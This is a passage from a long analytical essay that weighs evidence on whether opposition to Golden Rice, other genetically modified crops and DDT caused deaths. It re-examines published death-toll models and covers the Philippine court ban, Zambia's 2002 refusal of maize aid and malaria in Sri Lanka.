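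Olvera first estimates how much vitamin A a child would get from the rice. The calculation uses 6.3 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, the midpoint of field measurements from the Philippines (3.6) and Bangladesh (about 9), because the richest lines were laboratory plants. Some of the beta-carotene breaks down in storage and cooking. The table shows the calculation for an Indian child's daily portion, first with the share that Olvera assumes survives storage and then with a much lower share.

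| Step for an Indian child | 65 percent survives storage | 13 percent survives storage |
|---|---|---|
| Rice eaten per day (30 percent of the average person's 397 grams) | 119 g | 119 g |
| Beta-carotene in that rice at harvest | 751 µg | 751 µg |
| Left after storage | 488 µg | 98 µg |
| Left after cooking (60 percent) | 293 µg | 59 µg |
| Vitamin A the body makes from it (3.8 to 1) | 77 µg | 15 µg |
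| Share of the daily requirement of 400 µg | 19 percent | 4 percent |
| Share of the full health benefit | 37 percent | 14 percent |

The last row is larger than the one above it because Olvera assumes that the first few micrograms help a deficient child most, so the code raises the share of the requirement to the power of 0.6. To get the number of deaths, it starts with all deaths of children under five and estimates the share due to vitamin A deficiency. It then removes the children whom supplements already protect, and multiplies the rest by the share who would be eating Golden Rice and by the health benefit.

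The lower storage figure comes from Olvera's own table of inputs. A 2017 laboratory study found that Golden Rice kept about 60 percent of its beta-carotene after three weeks and about 13 percent after ten. Olvera assumes that 65 percent survives three to six months in a tropical climate, which is more than the study found after three weeks. Using 13 percent instead lowers the estimated deaths by 62 percent in every country. The total falls from 106,000 to about 40,000, with a range of 27,000 to 54,000. An Indian child would then need about 3.1 kilograms of rice a day to meet the full vitamin A requirement, almost exactly the amount Greenpeace gave for the prototype.

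Thirteen percent is probably too low as an average. A family that begins eating its harvest at once gets more beta-carotene in the first weeks, and IRRI is breeding lines that lose less. Olvera also seems to have overestimated the loss in cooking. The source cited for it gives 20 to 25 percent, but the code uses 40 percent. Correcting this would raise the estimated death toll by about a sixth. Even so, if a harvest has to last a family six months, the average share that survives storage will be far below 65 percent.

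The other inputs matter just as much. The power of 0.6 is an estimate. If the benefit were proportional to the dose, the figure of 106,000 deaths would fall to about 54,000, and the figure of 40,000 to about 11,000. The conversion rate of 3.8 to 1 comes from a study of healthy adults, and using the WHO's rate of 12 to 1 would halve the toll.

Stone and Glover doubt that deficient children would do as well as those adults. The body needs fat to absorb beta-carotene, and these children seldom eat much of it. Many also have gut parasites or infections that interfere with the conversion. A 2012 trial found that Golden Rice was a very efficient source of vitamin A for Chinese children, but the journal retracted it in 2015 because the researchers had not told participants that the rice was genetically modified. The journal did not dispute the results, but the children had eaten balanced meals containing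 fat, so the trial could not show whether the rice would help a malnourished child. In 2013 IRRI itself said that nobody had yet determined whether eating the rice every day improves the vitamin A status of deficient people.

### What if the rice came later?

Olvera assumes that the rice was ready by 2005 and that countries would have launched it between 2006 and 2013, with India starting in 2009. But breeders had not yet put the genes into varieties that Asian farmers grew, and the first event they chose (a line descended from a single gene insertion) failed. The next table shows the results of rerunning Olvera's code for India with later launch dates.

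| Launch in India | Deaths prevented by 2024, with 65 percent surviving storage | With 13 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 (Olvera's date) | 79,000 | 30,000 |
| 2014 | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| 2017 (first application in the Philippines) | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Assuming a launch five years later reduces the estimated toll by two thirds, because the rice would have spread slowly at first and the number of Indian children dying each year was falling. In Olvera's model, the rice reaches half of its eventual users eight years after launch and ultimately makes up 70 percent of the rice supply it could reach. That pattern is based partly on IR8, a variety that spread from 3 percent of the Philippine farmers surveyed in 1966 to 75 percent in 1980. Farmers switched to IR8 because it produced much bigger harvests. Golden Rice offers no such advantage, so 70 percent is optimistic unless governments pay farmers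 to grow it.

The model's estimate of how many children were deficient is probably also too high. It starts with a survey from around 2000, in which 57 percent of Indian children lacked vitamin A, and reduces the rate by 2 percent a year. That gives about 40 percent in 2017. A national survey in 2016–18, which used newer methods, found 17.5 percent. Using that rate would cut the estimated Indian deaths for those years by about half.

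One critic objected that the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the causes of death worldwide, attributed only about 17,000 deaths to vitamin A deficiency in 2021. Olvera's inputs imply about 63,000 such deaths that year in India alone, even after excluding children protected by supplements. They also imply that Golden Rice would have prevented about 12 percent of those deaths. The same share of 17,000 is about 2,000 deaths, but Olvera's model gives 10,300 for 2021. The 17,000 may be too low, since it is hard to tell which measles or diarrhoea deaths a better diet would have prevented. But the model can be right about 2021 only if the Global Burden of Disease figure is several times too small.

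Olvera's figure for blindness, 210,000 to 425,000 children, is weaker still. Olvera multiplies the deaths by two to four, on the grounds that two to four times as many children go blind from the deficiency as die of it. That ratio resembles an old WHO finding that about half of the children who go blind die within a year. But most of the deaths in Olvera's model are from infections in children who never went blind, so the number of deaths is a poor basis for estimating how many went blind.

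### Vitamin A capsules

Many poor countries already give young children large doses of vitamin A, usually in a capsule every four to six months. Olvera reports that these supplements reach about 75 percent of the targeted children worldwide and about 60 percent in India. The estimate assumes that they protect 70 percent of the children who get them. Unlike many estimates of deaths from delay, it therefore accounts for a substitute.

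The supplement trials are also the best evidence on whether vitamin A saves lives. Pooling them by one method gives a 24 percent reduction in child deaths, while a method that puts more weight on large trials gives 12 percent. The difference comes mostly from one trial, DEVTA, which covered about a million children in northern India and found a reduction of only 4 percent. Olvera uses the midpoint, 18 percent, and declines to rely on DEVTA alone. That is reasonable for a worldwide estimate, but three quarters of the 106,000 deaths are in India, where DEVTA took place. If the reduction were 4 percent, the total would be about 24,000 deaths, even with Olvera's figure for storage.

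Vitamin A supplements are a problem for any claim that opposition to Golden Rice killed a very large number of children. Golden Rice could prevent many deaths only if vitamin A does, and in that case India could have saved the same children by giving out more capsules. Bangladesh has reached about 90 percent of its children with capsules. In Olvera's model, raising India's coverage to that level would prevent about 36 percent of the remaining deficiency deaths, compared with about 14 percent for Golden Rice once it had spread as far as Olvera expects.

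Supporters answer that India had decades to expand its capsule programme and still misses two children in five. This is a good answer, because Golden Rice should be compared with what India would have done without it, and the evidence suggests that India would have gone on missing those children. Capsules also have to reach every child twice a year, while farmers can save and replant seed. Wesseler and Zilberman cite estimates that Golden Rice would cost India between $3 and $19 for each DALY saved, much less than the alternatives. At that price, the rice would have been worth trying even if it prevented far fewer deaths than Olvera estimates.

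Other countries have made more progress without Golden Rice. According to Stone and Glover, the Philippines halved its rate of childhood vitamin A deficiency with conventional nutrition programmes while IRRI was still breeding the rice there.

### Was it the breeding or the rules?

Stone and Glover argue that activists did little to delay the rice. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, Stone said in 2016 that the rice had not done well in test plots and that nobody had yet submitted it to the Philippine regulator. The test plot that protesters destroyed in 2013 was one small plot among many, in trials that ran for years at several sites. The Philippine Supreme Court had suspended trials of genetically modified crops only a few months before Stone spoke, too recently to explain a delay that supporters dated from 2002.

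They also doubt that farmers would have grown it. *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes their interviews and surveys of more than 115 farmers in Nueva Ecija, one of the main Philippine rice regions. Farmers there chose seed for its performance and for what buyers wanted, and they had switched from the varieties into which IRRI had bred the new genes. Many families with children deficient in vitamin A have no rice land. Deficiency was worst in a mountain province where farmers are unlikely to plant lowland rice, and in part of Manila, where nobody grows rice. These families would have had to buy Golden Rice and could not have paid extra for it.

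Potrykus and Adrian Dubock, a member of the board that oversees the project, blame regulation. In a passage quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Activists played 'no role' in delaying Golden Rice?*, Dubock wrote that rules for modified crops had "shaped and impeded" the research at every step since the board's first meeting in August 2000. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving modified organisms between countries, made it harder for the project's breeders to share seed. Fear of legal liability drove away partners and funders. Ed Regis, a science writer, made a similar case in a 2019 book, arguing that government rules did more damage than protesters.

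Regulation may also have caused some of the breeding problems that Stone and Glover describe. Regulators approve a modified crop one event at a time, and each event needs its own expensive safety tests. A project with little money therefore has to choose one event early and cross it into one local variety after another. Without that rule, breeders could have taken several events through field trials at once and kept whichever grew best. Wesseler and Zilberman point out that plant scientists warned about this in 2005, before IRRI's first choice failed and set the project back several years. Breeders released better varieties during the delay, which helps explain why farmers had lost interest in the ones used for Golden Rice by the time it was ready.

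This is a strong argument, but it explains only part of the delay. The prototype's low beta-carotene was a scientific problem that Syngenta didn't solve until 2005. Breeding a new trait into local varieties and testing it over several seasons takes years under any rules. A project free to test many events at once could perhaps have had a crop ready for farmers by about 2012, five years earlier than IRRI did. India would then have needed time to breed the trait into its own varieties, so the 2014 row of the table is a reasonable guess at what it might have achieved. With the lower figures for deficiency, that row implies between a few thousand and about 20,000 child deaths in India by 2024.

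It is harder to say how many of these deaths were due to opponents. Destroying one plot made almost no difference, but campaigning for strict rules probably had a much larger effect. Greenpeace takes credit for helping to create the Cartagena Protocol. Wesseler and Zilberman say heavy domestic opposition kept India's government from considering the rice in 2016. But governments had other reasons to regulate modified crops, and some would have done so without Greenpeace.

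### The Philippines and Bangladesh

The Philippines is the only country that has approved Golden Rice for planting, so its delays are the easiest to trace. PhilRice applied for field trials and for use as food on 28 February 2017. That April, Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, sent a protest letter and asked for a formal hearing. The regulator permitted field trials in May 2019, approved the rice as food in December 2019 and approved it for planting in July 2021, more than four years after the first applications. By then, PhilRice notes, food-safety regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had cleared it. ISAAA, a group that promotes genetically modified crops, reports in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) that each Philippine evaluation is supposed to take 35 to 40 working days.

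Farmers harvested almost 70 tons of Golden Rice in 2022, enough to feed about 600 Filipinos for a year. That October, Greenpeace, MASIPAG and others asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit and ordered PhilRice to stop growing the rice commercially.

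Justice Ong (2024), who wrote the decision, gave a procedural reason and a precautionary one. Philippine rules require a local committee to assess the risks before a field trial, and one member must be an elected local official. The committee for Isabela province had no one in that role when PhilRice applied. PhilRice asked to add one on 28 May 2019, eight days after it received the permit. The court held that this invalidated the field-trial permit and the planting permit that depended on it. It refused to accept that PhilRice had substantially complied with the rule, because of the possible risks to people and the environment. It also held that courts must apply the precautionary principle when there is no full scientific certainty about the link between a human activity and an environmental effect. The ban lasts until the government submits proof of safety and compliance with every legal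 requirement.

Few new crops could meet a demand for full certainty. The court's original order also stopped all new applications to grow, test or import any modified organism. The groups that had won the case asked the court to change this part, because the country depends on imported modified maize and soya for animal feed. The court dropped it in August 2024, according to the Inquirer's *CA: Only Bt eggplant, Golden Rice covered by ruling banning GMOs*, but kept the ban on Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant.

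PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling (Arcalas, 2024, *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged*). In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force (Manila Bulletin, 2025, *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo*), and Olvera lists the case as still pending in 2026. Government projects to support the rice have also stopped. Despite the ban, regulators cleared another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, for planting in April 2026.

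Even if PhilRice wins, people might not eat the rice. In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, described in ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), people were more willing to eat it if they had reliable information and expected to find it in shops. The ban prevents farmers and shops from building up a supply.

The Philippine ruling has probably caused few deaths so far. Olvera estimates that Golden Rice would save about 130 Filipino children a year if all rice grown in the country were Golden Rice, or about 50 if only 13 percent of the beta-carotene survived storage. Very little was in use when the court stepped in, although a long ban also delays any later growth.

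The government of Bangladesh received an application to plant Golden Rice in 2017 and had not decided on it as of 2026. This is a clearer case of regulatory delay than India's, because breeders had put the trait into a local variety and asked permission to release it. But supplements reach nearly nine in ten Bangladeshi children, so fewer lives are at stake. Olvera's model gives about 270 lives a year if all the country's rice were golden, or about 100 with the lower storage figure.

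## Did restrictions on other genetically modified crops cost lives?

Golden Rice is unusual among genetically modified crops because its makers designed it to prevent a disease. Most of the others resist insects, plant diseases or weedkillers, so farmers harvest more or spray less. Restrictions on these crops have cost farmers money, and some of that loss is well documented. The evidence that the restrictions also killed people is weaker than it is for Golden Rice, and comes mainly from Zambia's refusal of American food aid in 2002 and a set of estimates for Africa.

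### Zambia refuses American maize

In 2002 drought and floods left Zambia's cereal harvest a third below the average of the previous five years. *Sustained Efforts Needed to Help Southern Africa Recover from Food Crisis* (2003), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimates that 2.8 million Zambians, more than a quarter of the population, were at risk of famine. The United States offered maize from its ordinary supply. American grain handlers usually mix genetically modified and unmodified maize, so any shipment could contain both.

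Zambia sent scientists abroad to study the question. They concluded that nobody had settled whether the maize might be toxic or cause allergies (Zerbe 2004, *Feeding the famine*). They also feared that it would crossbreed with local varieties and endanger exports to Europe, such as baby corn and honey. In September the government demanded the removal of 19,000 tons already in the country, and by early November it had turned away another 57,000. The combined 76,000 tons was enough to feed 1.5 million people for three months.

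Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe had similar worries but accepted the maize once it was milled, because farmers could not plant flour. Zambia refused even the flour. Milling removes the threat to local crops and exports, so only the fear about health could justify that decision, and it was a weak reason. Americans had been eating modified maize since 1996 without apparent harm. Critics of the technology replied that Zambians ate far more maize than Americans and that hunger might change its effects, but they had no evidence of harm. Zerbe suspects that the government had another motive. By then forecasters expected a good harvest, and Zambian farmers did not want free American grain to push down their prices.

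The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN agency running the relief effort, replaced the maize with unmodified grain, bought mostly from South Africa. According to an article reposted by the campaign group GMWatch, the Netherlands paid for almost 10,000 tons for Zambia, due to start arriving in mid-November. By March 2003, imports and food aid had more than covered the country's cereal shortfall, but much of the food came late. In a survey covering August to December, 58 percent of Zambian households said they had gone a whole day without food.

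If the refusal had been the main cause of the delay, Zambia should have done much worse than its neighbours. The table shows how many of the intended recipients WFP was reaching in each country by November 2002, according to its own evaluation (WFP 2003).

| Country | Policy on American maize | Share of intended recipients reached |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | Preferred milling but seldom insisted | nearly 100 percent |
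| Swaziland | No objection | 75 percent |
| Zambia | Refused all of it | 45 percent |
| Mozambique | Milled only | 40 percent |
| Lesotho | Asked for milling | 35 percent |
| Zimbabwe | Milled only | 30 percent |

Zambia did slightly better than three countries that took the maize in some form. But the two countries with the fewest restrictions did best, and American officials thought the lighter restrictions were part of the reason. At one point more than 80,000 tons of maize for Zimbabwe sat in foreign ports waiting for permits. Fear of modified grain probably slowed the relief effort across the region, but it was one cause among several. Donors had been slow everywhere, Mozambique had bad roads, and Zimbabwe limited the number of charities that could hand out food.

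Nobody has traced a death to Zambia's refusal, and WFP found no famine during its operation. Guy Scott, a former Zambian agriculture minister, pointed out that in the three months after the ban WFP delivered less than a third of the food it thought necessary, and in the next two months less than half. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *The famine that wasn't*, that there was no evidence of more deaths, and he argued that WFP had overestimated the number of people in need by a factor of at least two. In The Western Producer's *No one dying because of GM rejection* (2002), a Zambian agriculture dean insisted that nobody was starving. The head of WFP expected to avoid "a serious loss of life" but did not rule out some deaths.

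This is poor evidence that nobody died, because hardly anyone was counting deaths. The Monitor noted that there were no statistics on whether deaths had increased, and Zambia lacked the technical capacity to repeat nutrition surveys during the crisis. About 18 in every 1,000 Zambians died each year at the time, so nearly 7,000 of the 1.5 million people the maize could have fed would have died in any three months. If hunger had raised that number by 5 percent, about 340 more people would have died, and the available data would not have shown the increase.

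UNICEF found that more Zambian children were underweight in 2001–2003, but that period began before the refusal. AIDS is another possible cause. *Putting It Together* cites research on the 2002 drought that found child nutrition worsened fastest where HIV was common. The best-documented hunger deaths of the crisis were in Malawi, where at least 500 to 1,000 people died between January and April 2002. They died after the government had sold its grain reserve and before the dispute over modified maize.

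Zambia's decision may still have been a bad one. When the government turned away the first 19,000 tons, it could not be sure that other food would arrive in time, and it was protecting people from a danger that nobody had shown to exist. But the United States could also have reduced the risk by buying food in the region instead of continuing to send American grain. WFP found that food bought in the region took one to three months to reach people, while shipments of donated food took three to five. Zerbe points out that Kenya, Tanzania, South Africa and Uganda together held more than 1.6 million tons of maize.

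### Was Europe to blame?

The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues in *Starved for Science* (2008) that African governments kept out modified crops largely because of Europe. Europeans have plenty to eat, so they lose little by rejecting a technology that mainly helps farmers. Europe buys Africa's exports, funds much of its aid and helped African governments write their rules on modified crops. In Paarlberg's view, it passed on its caution to poor countries that had more to lose from it.

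Zambia is one of his examples. According to a summary from the University of Pittsburgh, British supermarkets telephoned Agriflora, a Lusaka company that grew vegetables for export, and warned that its sales of organic baby corn would be at risk if modified maize entered the country. Agriflora and other exporters then took the matter to President Levy Mwanawasa. They had reason to worry, since American maize exports to the European Union fell from $305 million in 1995, the year before American farmers began planting modified maize, to $2 million in 2001.

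Zerbe argues that African governments had good reason to protect their export markets and were not pawns of European campaigners. Their farmers could not compete with subsidised American and European farmers, so the governments hoped to earn more by selling unmodified and organic food. This defends the governments' judgement well, but it also supports half of Paarlberg's thesis, because a country that keeps out modified seed in order to sell to Europeans is responding to European rules and tastes, even if it does so rationally.

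The thesis fits some decisions better than others. It cannot explain why Zambia refused flour, which posed no threat to exports. In August 2002 the European Union said that the food aid was unlikely to endanger human health, although American officials complained that the statement was too late and too weak. South Africa traded heavily with Europe but had approved modified maize by 1998. Trade could also lead governments to accept the maize. Zerbe notes that Swaziland, which raised no objection to it, depended heavily on access to the American market.

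Paarlberg has stronger evidence about the rules themselves. In 2000 Uganda refused to allow field trials of insect-resistant cotton and maize, partly because it had no national policy on the safety of modified crops. Many African governments thought the Cartagena Protocol required them to have a biosafety law before they could approve any modified crop. The treaty lets a country decide without one, but writing a law gave opponents years to delay the crops.

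### Deaths inferred from stunting

Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, two of the economists who studied Golden Rice, later tried to measure what such delays cost Africa. In *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017) studied a cowpea that resists the pod borer, an insect-resistant maize, and a disease-resistant cooking banana. They used forecasts of how much each crop would raise yields and assumed that its use would level off at 40 percent after 20 years. They then calculated the gain to farmers, who would have more to sell, and to buyers, who would pay less.

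They then estimated the effect on stunting, in which a child is much too short for their age, usually because of long-term poor nutrition or illness. They valued each case prevented at $1,000 in future productivity, and estimated lives saved separately. The table shows the cost of a one-year delay, in millions of dollars. The death figures come from a wider set of assumptions, with use levelling off at anywhere from 40 to 100 percent.

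| Crop | Lost by farmers and buyers | Stunting, first method | Stunting, second method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowpea, Nigeria | 28.0 | 18.6 | 5.2 | 100–3,000 |
| Maize, Kenya | 18.6 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 440–4,000 |
| Banana, Uganda | 52.3 | 45.1 | 4.7 | 500–5,500 |

The two methods of estimating the effect on stunting give very different results. The first converts the extra harvest into calories. The average Ugandan eats about 300 kilograms of cooking bananas a year, so a 20 percent bigger harvest provides 60 kilograms more, or 53,400 calories a year. The paper treats this as about 10 percent of what a person needs and assumes that stunting falls by the same percentage. But that implies a need of only 1,400 calories a day, about right for a five-year-old, so the method assumes that a small child eats as much of the extra harvest as the average person. The second method uses a statistical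 study of what has reduced child undernutrition in the past, and for Kenya and Uganda it gives a benefit about a tenth as large.

The cowpea estimate also assumes that people would eat 25 percent more cowpeas, although the paper lists a yield gain of only 12.5 percent. Using the lower figure would halve the estimated effect on stunting. But the calculation counts only calories, and cowpeas are also rich in protein, so it may miss part of their value to a malnourished child.

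The paper is also unclear about how long a delay some of its death tolls cover. It describes the Ugandan figure as lives the banana might have saved over the past decade, but its conclusion says the death tolls show the effect of a one-year delay. The annual toll could differ by a factor of ten depending on which is right.

It is also unclear whether the banana was ready. Wesseler and colleagues say that Uganda could have introduced it in 2007, but field trials only began that year, and they say in a note that the crop's current status is unknown. The case is stronger for Kenya's maize. Its developers had planned to get the first varieties to farmers by 2006, and the government banned modified crops altogether in 2012.

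Nigeria's cowpea is the clearest case because farmers eventually got it. In 2017 its developers expected seed to be available that year. Nigeria's biosafety agency approved the crop in January 2019, and farmers began planting it in June 2021, so waiting for approval took up about half of the four-year delay. *Opportunities for Orphan Crops* estimates the crop's long-run net benefits to Nigeria at $336 million and mentions early growers who reported bigger harvests and less spraying. Wesseler and colleagues' range implies 200 to 6,000 deaths from a two-year delay. The lower end is more believable because their estimate of the money lost in a one-year delay is about 15 cents per Nigerian, and no trial has shown that growing the cowpea reduces stunting or deaths.

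### Eggplant in Bangladesh and India

The evidence on income is much better for eggplant, called brinjal in South Asia. A caterpillar, the fruit and shoot borer, ruins much of the crop, and farmers spray heavily to control it. The Indian seed company Mahyco added a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to the caterpillar (Shelton, Hossain and colleagues, *Bt Eggplant Project in Bangladesh*, 2018). India's regulatory committee cleared the crop in October 2009. In February 2010, after public hearings, the environment minister halted it indefinitely, citing opposition from state governments and the need for more safety studies. Bangladesh approved the same technology in 2013.

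Researchers could therefore test in Bangladesh what Indian farmers were missing. Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues (2021), in *The Impacts of GM Foods*, chose at random which groups of farmers would grow the modified eggplant. Compared with the control group, those farmers harvested 51 percent more per hectare, threw away less of the fruit and spent 37.5 percent less on pesticides.

IFPRI, the food policy institute that ran the trial, reports in its own summary that the crop raised yields by 42 percent and profits by $400 per hectare. It also reports that the pesticides farmers used were 56 percent less toxic to the environment. People in households growing the crop reported 10 percent fewer symptoms of pesticide exposure. The symptom result is less certain than the yield result, because people who know they are growing a safer crop may notice or report fewer symptoms.

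Farmers outside a trial may gain less. In a 2019 survey reported in *Impact of Bt Brinjal Cultivation in the Market Value Chain* (Shelton, Sarwer and colleagues, 2020), Bt brinjal yields were only 19.6 percent higher and revenue 21.7 percent higher. Some of the researchers worked for the project that promotes the crop, so they had no obvious reason to understate its benefits. But farmers chose their own seed, so those who chose the modified kind may have differed from the rest in other ways. Hossain, Hossain and Joshi (2025), in *Impact of genetically modified Brinjal (Bt brinjal) on farmers' income and production*, describe resistance from traditional farmers as a main barrier to wider use.

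These results allow a rough estimate of India's loss. The country grows eggplant on about 700,000 hectares. If half of it had switched and each hectare had earned an extra $400, farmers would have gained about $140 million a year. Bigger harvests would have lowered prices, moving some of the gain from farmers to shoppers. The estimate assumes that Indian farmers would have done as well as those in the trial, but it is based on a measured effect, unlike the forecasts for Africa.

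No similar calculation can estimate how many deaths, if any, the halt caused. A 10 percent drop in reported symptoms is weak evidence about fatal poisonings, which are far rarer. Lost income can harm health indirectly, since poor families may spend extra money on food or medicine. *Genetically Modified Crops and Food Security* notes that small farmers in developing countries make up about half of the world's undernourished people. The study also followed Indian cotton growers and found that insect-resistant cotton, which India had allowed since 2002, reduced food insecurity in their households by 15 to 20 percent. The eggplant would plausibly have improved some families' diets too, though it is a much smaller crop than cotton. How many lives this would have saved is unknown.

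### Approvals and court cases since 2025

In April 2026 the Philippines approved the planting of a rice modified to contain more iron and zinc, which its developers hope will reduce anaemia and stunting. Farmers cannot yet grow it widely. ISAAA says the next steps are to register a variety, get it into fields and evaluate its nutritional effects. Until that evaluation is finished, nobody can say how many people the rice would help, so any count of deaths from its delay would be premature.

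The official review is meant to be only a small part of the wait for such a crop. A former dean of public health at the University of the Philippines said that assessing a modified crop's safety takes 10 to 14 years in all. As with drugs, most of that time goes to testing.

An approval does not guarantee that farmers can use a crop. The Philippines approved an insect-resistant eggplant in 2022 and an insect-resistant cotton in 2023, according to ISAAA (2026), but the 2024 court ruling against Golden Rice stopped the eggplant too. Supporters of the technology have since turned to judges. In September 2025 ISAAA and a branch of Bayer, which sells modified seed, held a workshop at which more than 100 judges, academics and regulators called for courts to apply the precautionary principle in proportion to the risk. ISAAA and an industry group held another a year later, with representatives of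 the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. The proposal is sensible, but companies that profit from modified crops are a poor choice to teach it to the courts that rule on those crops.

In Kenya, too, opponents went to court after the government lifted its ten-year ban in October 2022. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended the government's decision until it could hear their case. Based on Wesseler and colleagues' figures, each further year without insect-resistant maize costs Kenyan farmers and buyers about $19 million, not counting any effects on health.

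## Did limits on DDT cause millions of malaria deaths?

Malaria programmes have sprayed DDT inside houses since the 1940s because it is cheap and long-lasting. Critics attribute more deaths to limits on DDT than to any other restriction. The boldest say Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962) inspired a worldwide ban, which halted a campaign on the verge of eradicating malaria and killed tens of millions of people. Some of Carson's detractors say she killed more people than Hitler. Steve Milloy, an American activist, used a "malaria clock" to blame the ban for every malaria death since 1972.

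Some versions of the claim are more cautious. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rachel Carson's legacy nothing to celebrate*, written in 2007 for the centenary of Carson's birth, suggests "several hundred thousand graves" and blames Western aid agencies as well as the ban. The most modest version is that donors sometimes discouraged poor countries from using DDT where it was the best choice. This is true, but it is hard to say how many people died as a result.

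### What governments restricted, and when

On 14 June 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled nearly all domestic uses of DDT, effective at the end of the year. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) lists exceptions for public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports. American companies could therefore keep selling DDT to malaria programmes abroad. American use had already fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, partly because insects had become resistant and better pesticides had appeared. The order caused no malaria deaths in the United States, because the country had already eliminated the disease.

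In 1955, WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide. It conceded in 1969, three years before the American order, that the goal was not feasible. The campaign never extended to most of sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria was worst.

The first global restriction was the Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants that took effect in 2004. It bans DDT in farming but lets countries make and use it against insects that carry disease. According to the BRS Conventions, the treaty's secretariat, a country may use DDT this way only where it has no safer, effective and affordable alternative, and it must report how much it uses. The treaty commits its members to phasing DDT out eventually but sets no date.

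There has never been a worldwide ban on using DDT against malaria, so the strongest version of the claim, that such a ban killed millions, is false. But pressure short of a ban could still have caused deaths.

### How house spraying works, and why it can stop working

After biting someone, many malaria mosquitoes rest on a nearby wall. DDT sprayed on the wall kills them by disrupting their nerves, and it remains effective for about six months. Spraying does little for the person just bitten, but it protects people the mosquito would have bitten later. The malaria parasite needs about ten days to develop inside a mosquito before the mosquito can transmit it, so a programme only has to kill most mosquitoes within that time.

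A small increase in the daily death rate therefore has a large effect. If *p* is the share of mosquitoes that survive each day and *n* is the number of days the parasite needs, then:

*malaria spread by each mosquito is proportional to pⁿ ÷ (−ln p)*

The top of the fraction is the share of mosquitoes that live long enough to become infectious. Dividing by −ln *p* accounts for how long those survivors keep biting. If spraying cuts daily survival from 90 percent to 70 percent, the share that lives ten days falls from 35 percent to 3 percent, and the survivors have less time left to bite. Together these effects cut transmission about fortyfold.

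A fortyfold cut in transmission is enough to eliminate malaria in some places but not in others. If one case would otherwise lead to ten more, the disease dies out. But *The ban of DDT did not cause millions to die from malaria* (Palmer, 2016) reports that in parts of tropical Africa, one case could lead to more than 100 others in a population new to the disease. A fortyfold cut would still leave each case causing more than two. This helps explain why the campaign succeeded in southern Europe and on some islands, and why DDT alone was unlikely to eradicate malaria from the worst-affected parts of Africa.

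Resistance makes the problem worse. A few mosquitoes carry mutations that make their nerves less sensitive to DDT or help them break it down. Spraying kills the others, so the resistant ones multiply. Farm spraying can speed this up because it reaches the fields and ditches where mosquitoes breed, exposing larvae as well as adults. It also uses far more insecticide than spraying houses. At the usual dose of two grams per square metre, a house with 200 square metres of wall needs 400 grams. The DDT that Americans used in 1959, mostly outdoors, could have treated about 90 million such houses.

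Scientists had confirmed DDT resistance in Greek malaria mosquitoes before the worldwide campaign began. By 1972, 19 species of malaria mosquito were resistant, according to The Nation's *Don’t Blame Environmentalists for Malaria*. Carson had warned in *Silent Spring* that overuse would make insecticides ineffective for disease control. Palmer suggests that banning DDT on farms may have kept it useful against malaria for longer. If so, some of the restrictions saved lives, though nobody has measured how many.

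### Sri Lanka, 1963 to 1969

Critics often cite Sri Lanka as proof that stopping DDT kills. The Competitive Enterprise Institute writes that malaria cases there fell from 2.8 million in 1948 to 17 in 1963, then rose into the hundreds of thousands soon after the country stopped using DDT. This account is broadly correct, but environmentalists played no part in the country's decision to stop. The table relies mainly on WHO's *Sri Lanka free of malaria* (2017).

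| Year | Reported cases | Spraying |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 91,990 | DDT in use across the country since 1947 |
| 1963 | 17, of which 6 caught locally | Nearly all spraying stops in April |
| 1969 | 538,000 | DDT back in use; resistance first reported |
| 1975 | about 400,000 | DDT resistance in all the main malaria mosquitoes |
| 1978 | 71,176 | Malathion, another insecticide, in use nationwide since 1977 |
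| 1987 | 687,599 | Malathion still in use |
| 2005 | 1,640 | Newer insecticides in high-risk areas, plus treated bed nets |
| 2012 | 23 caught locally | The last local case occurs in October |

Sri Lanka stopped spraying in April 1963 because WHO's eradication plan called for it. Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth (2014), in *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*, trace the plan to the discovery of DDT resistance in Greece. Health officials realised that DDT would work for only a limited time, so they decided to spray every house for a few years, break the chain of infection, and stop before resistance spread. Health workers would then look for any remaining cases and treat them. Sri Lanka's government accepted a five-year programme of this kind in 1956, six years before *Silent Spring*, began it in 1958, and stopped spraying on schedule.

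Sri Lanka's government reduced spraying in 1954 because cases were falling, but had to restore it quickly when malaria rose, according to *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012). In 1963, too, new cases appeared within months, and health workers resumed spraying in the affected areas. Despite these warnings, the government was too confident. The next year it disbanded many spray teams, as *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* describes, and money for the programme ran out. Health workers missed infections in remote jungle areas, and unusual weather helped mosquitoes breed. Abeyasinghe and colleagues put the total for 1967 and 1968 at 1.5 million cases.

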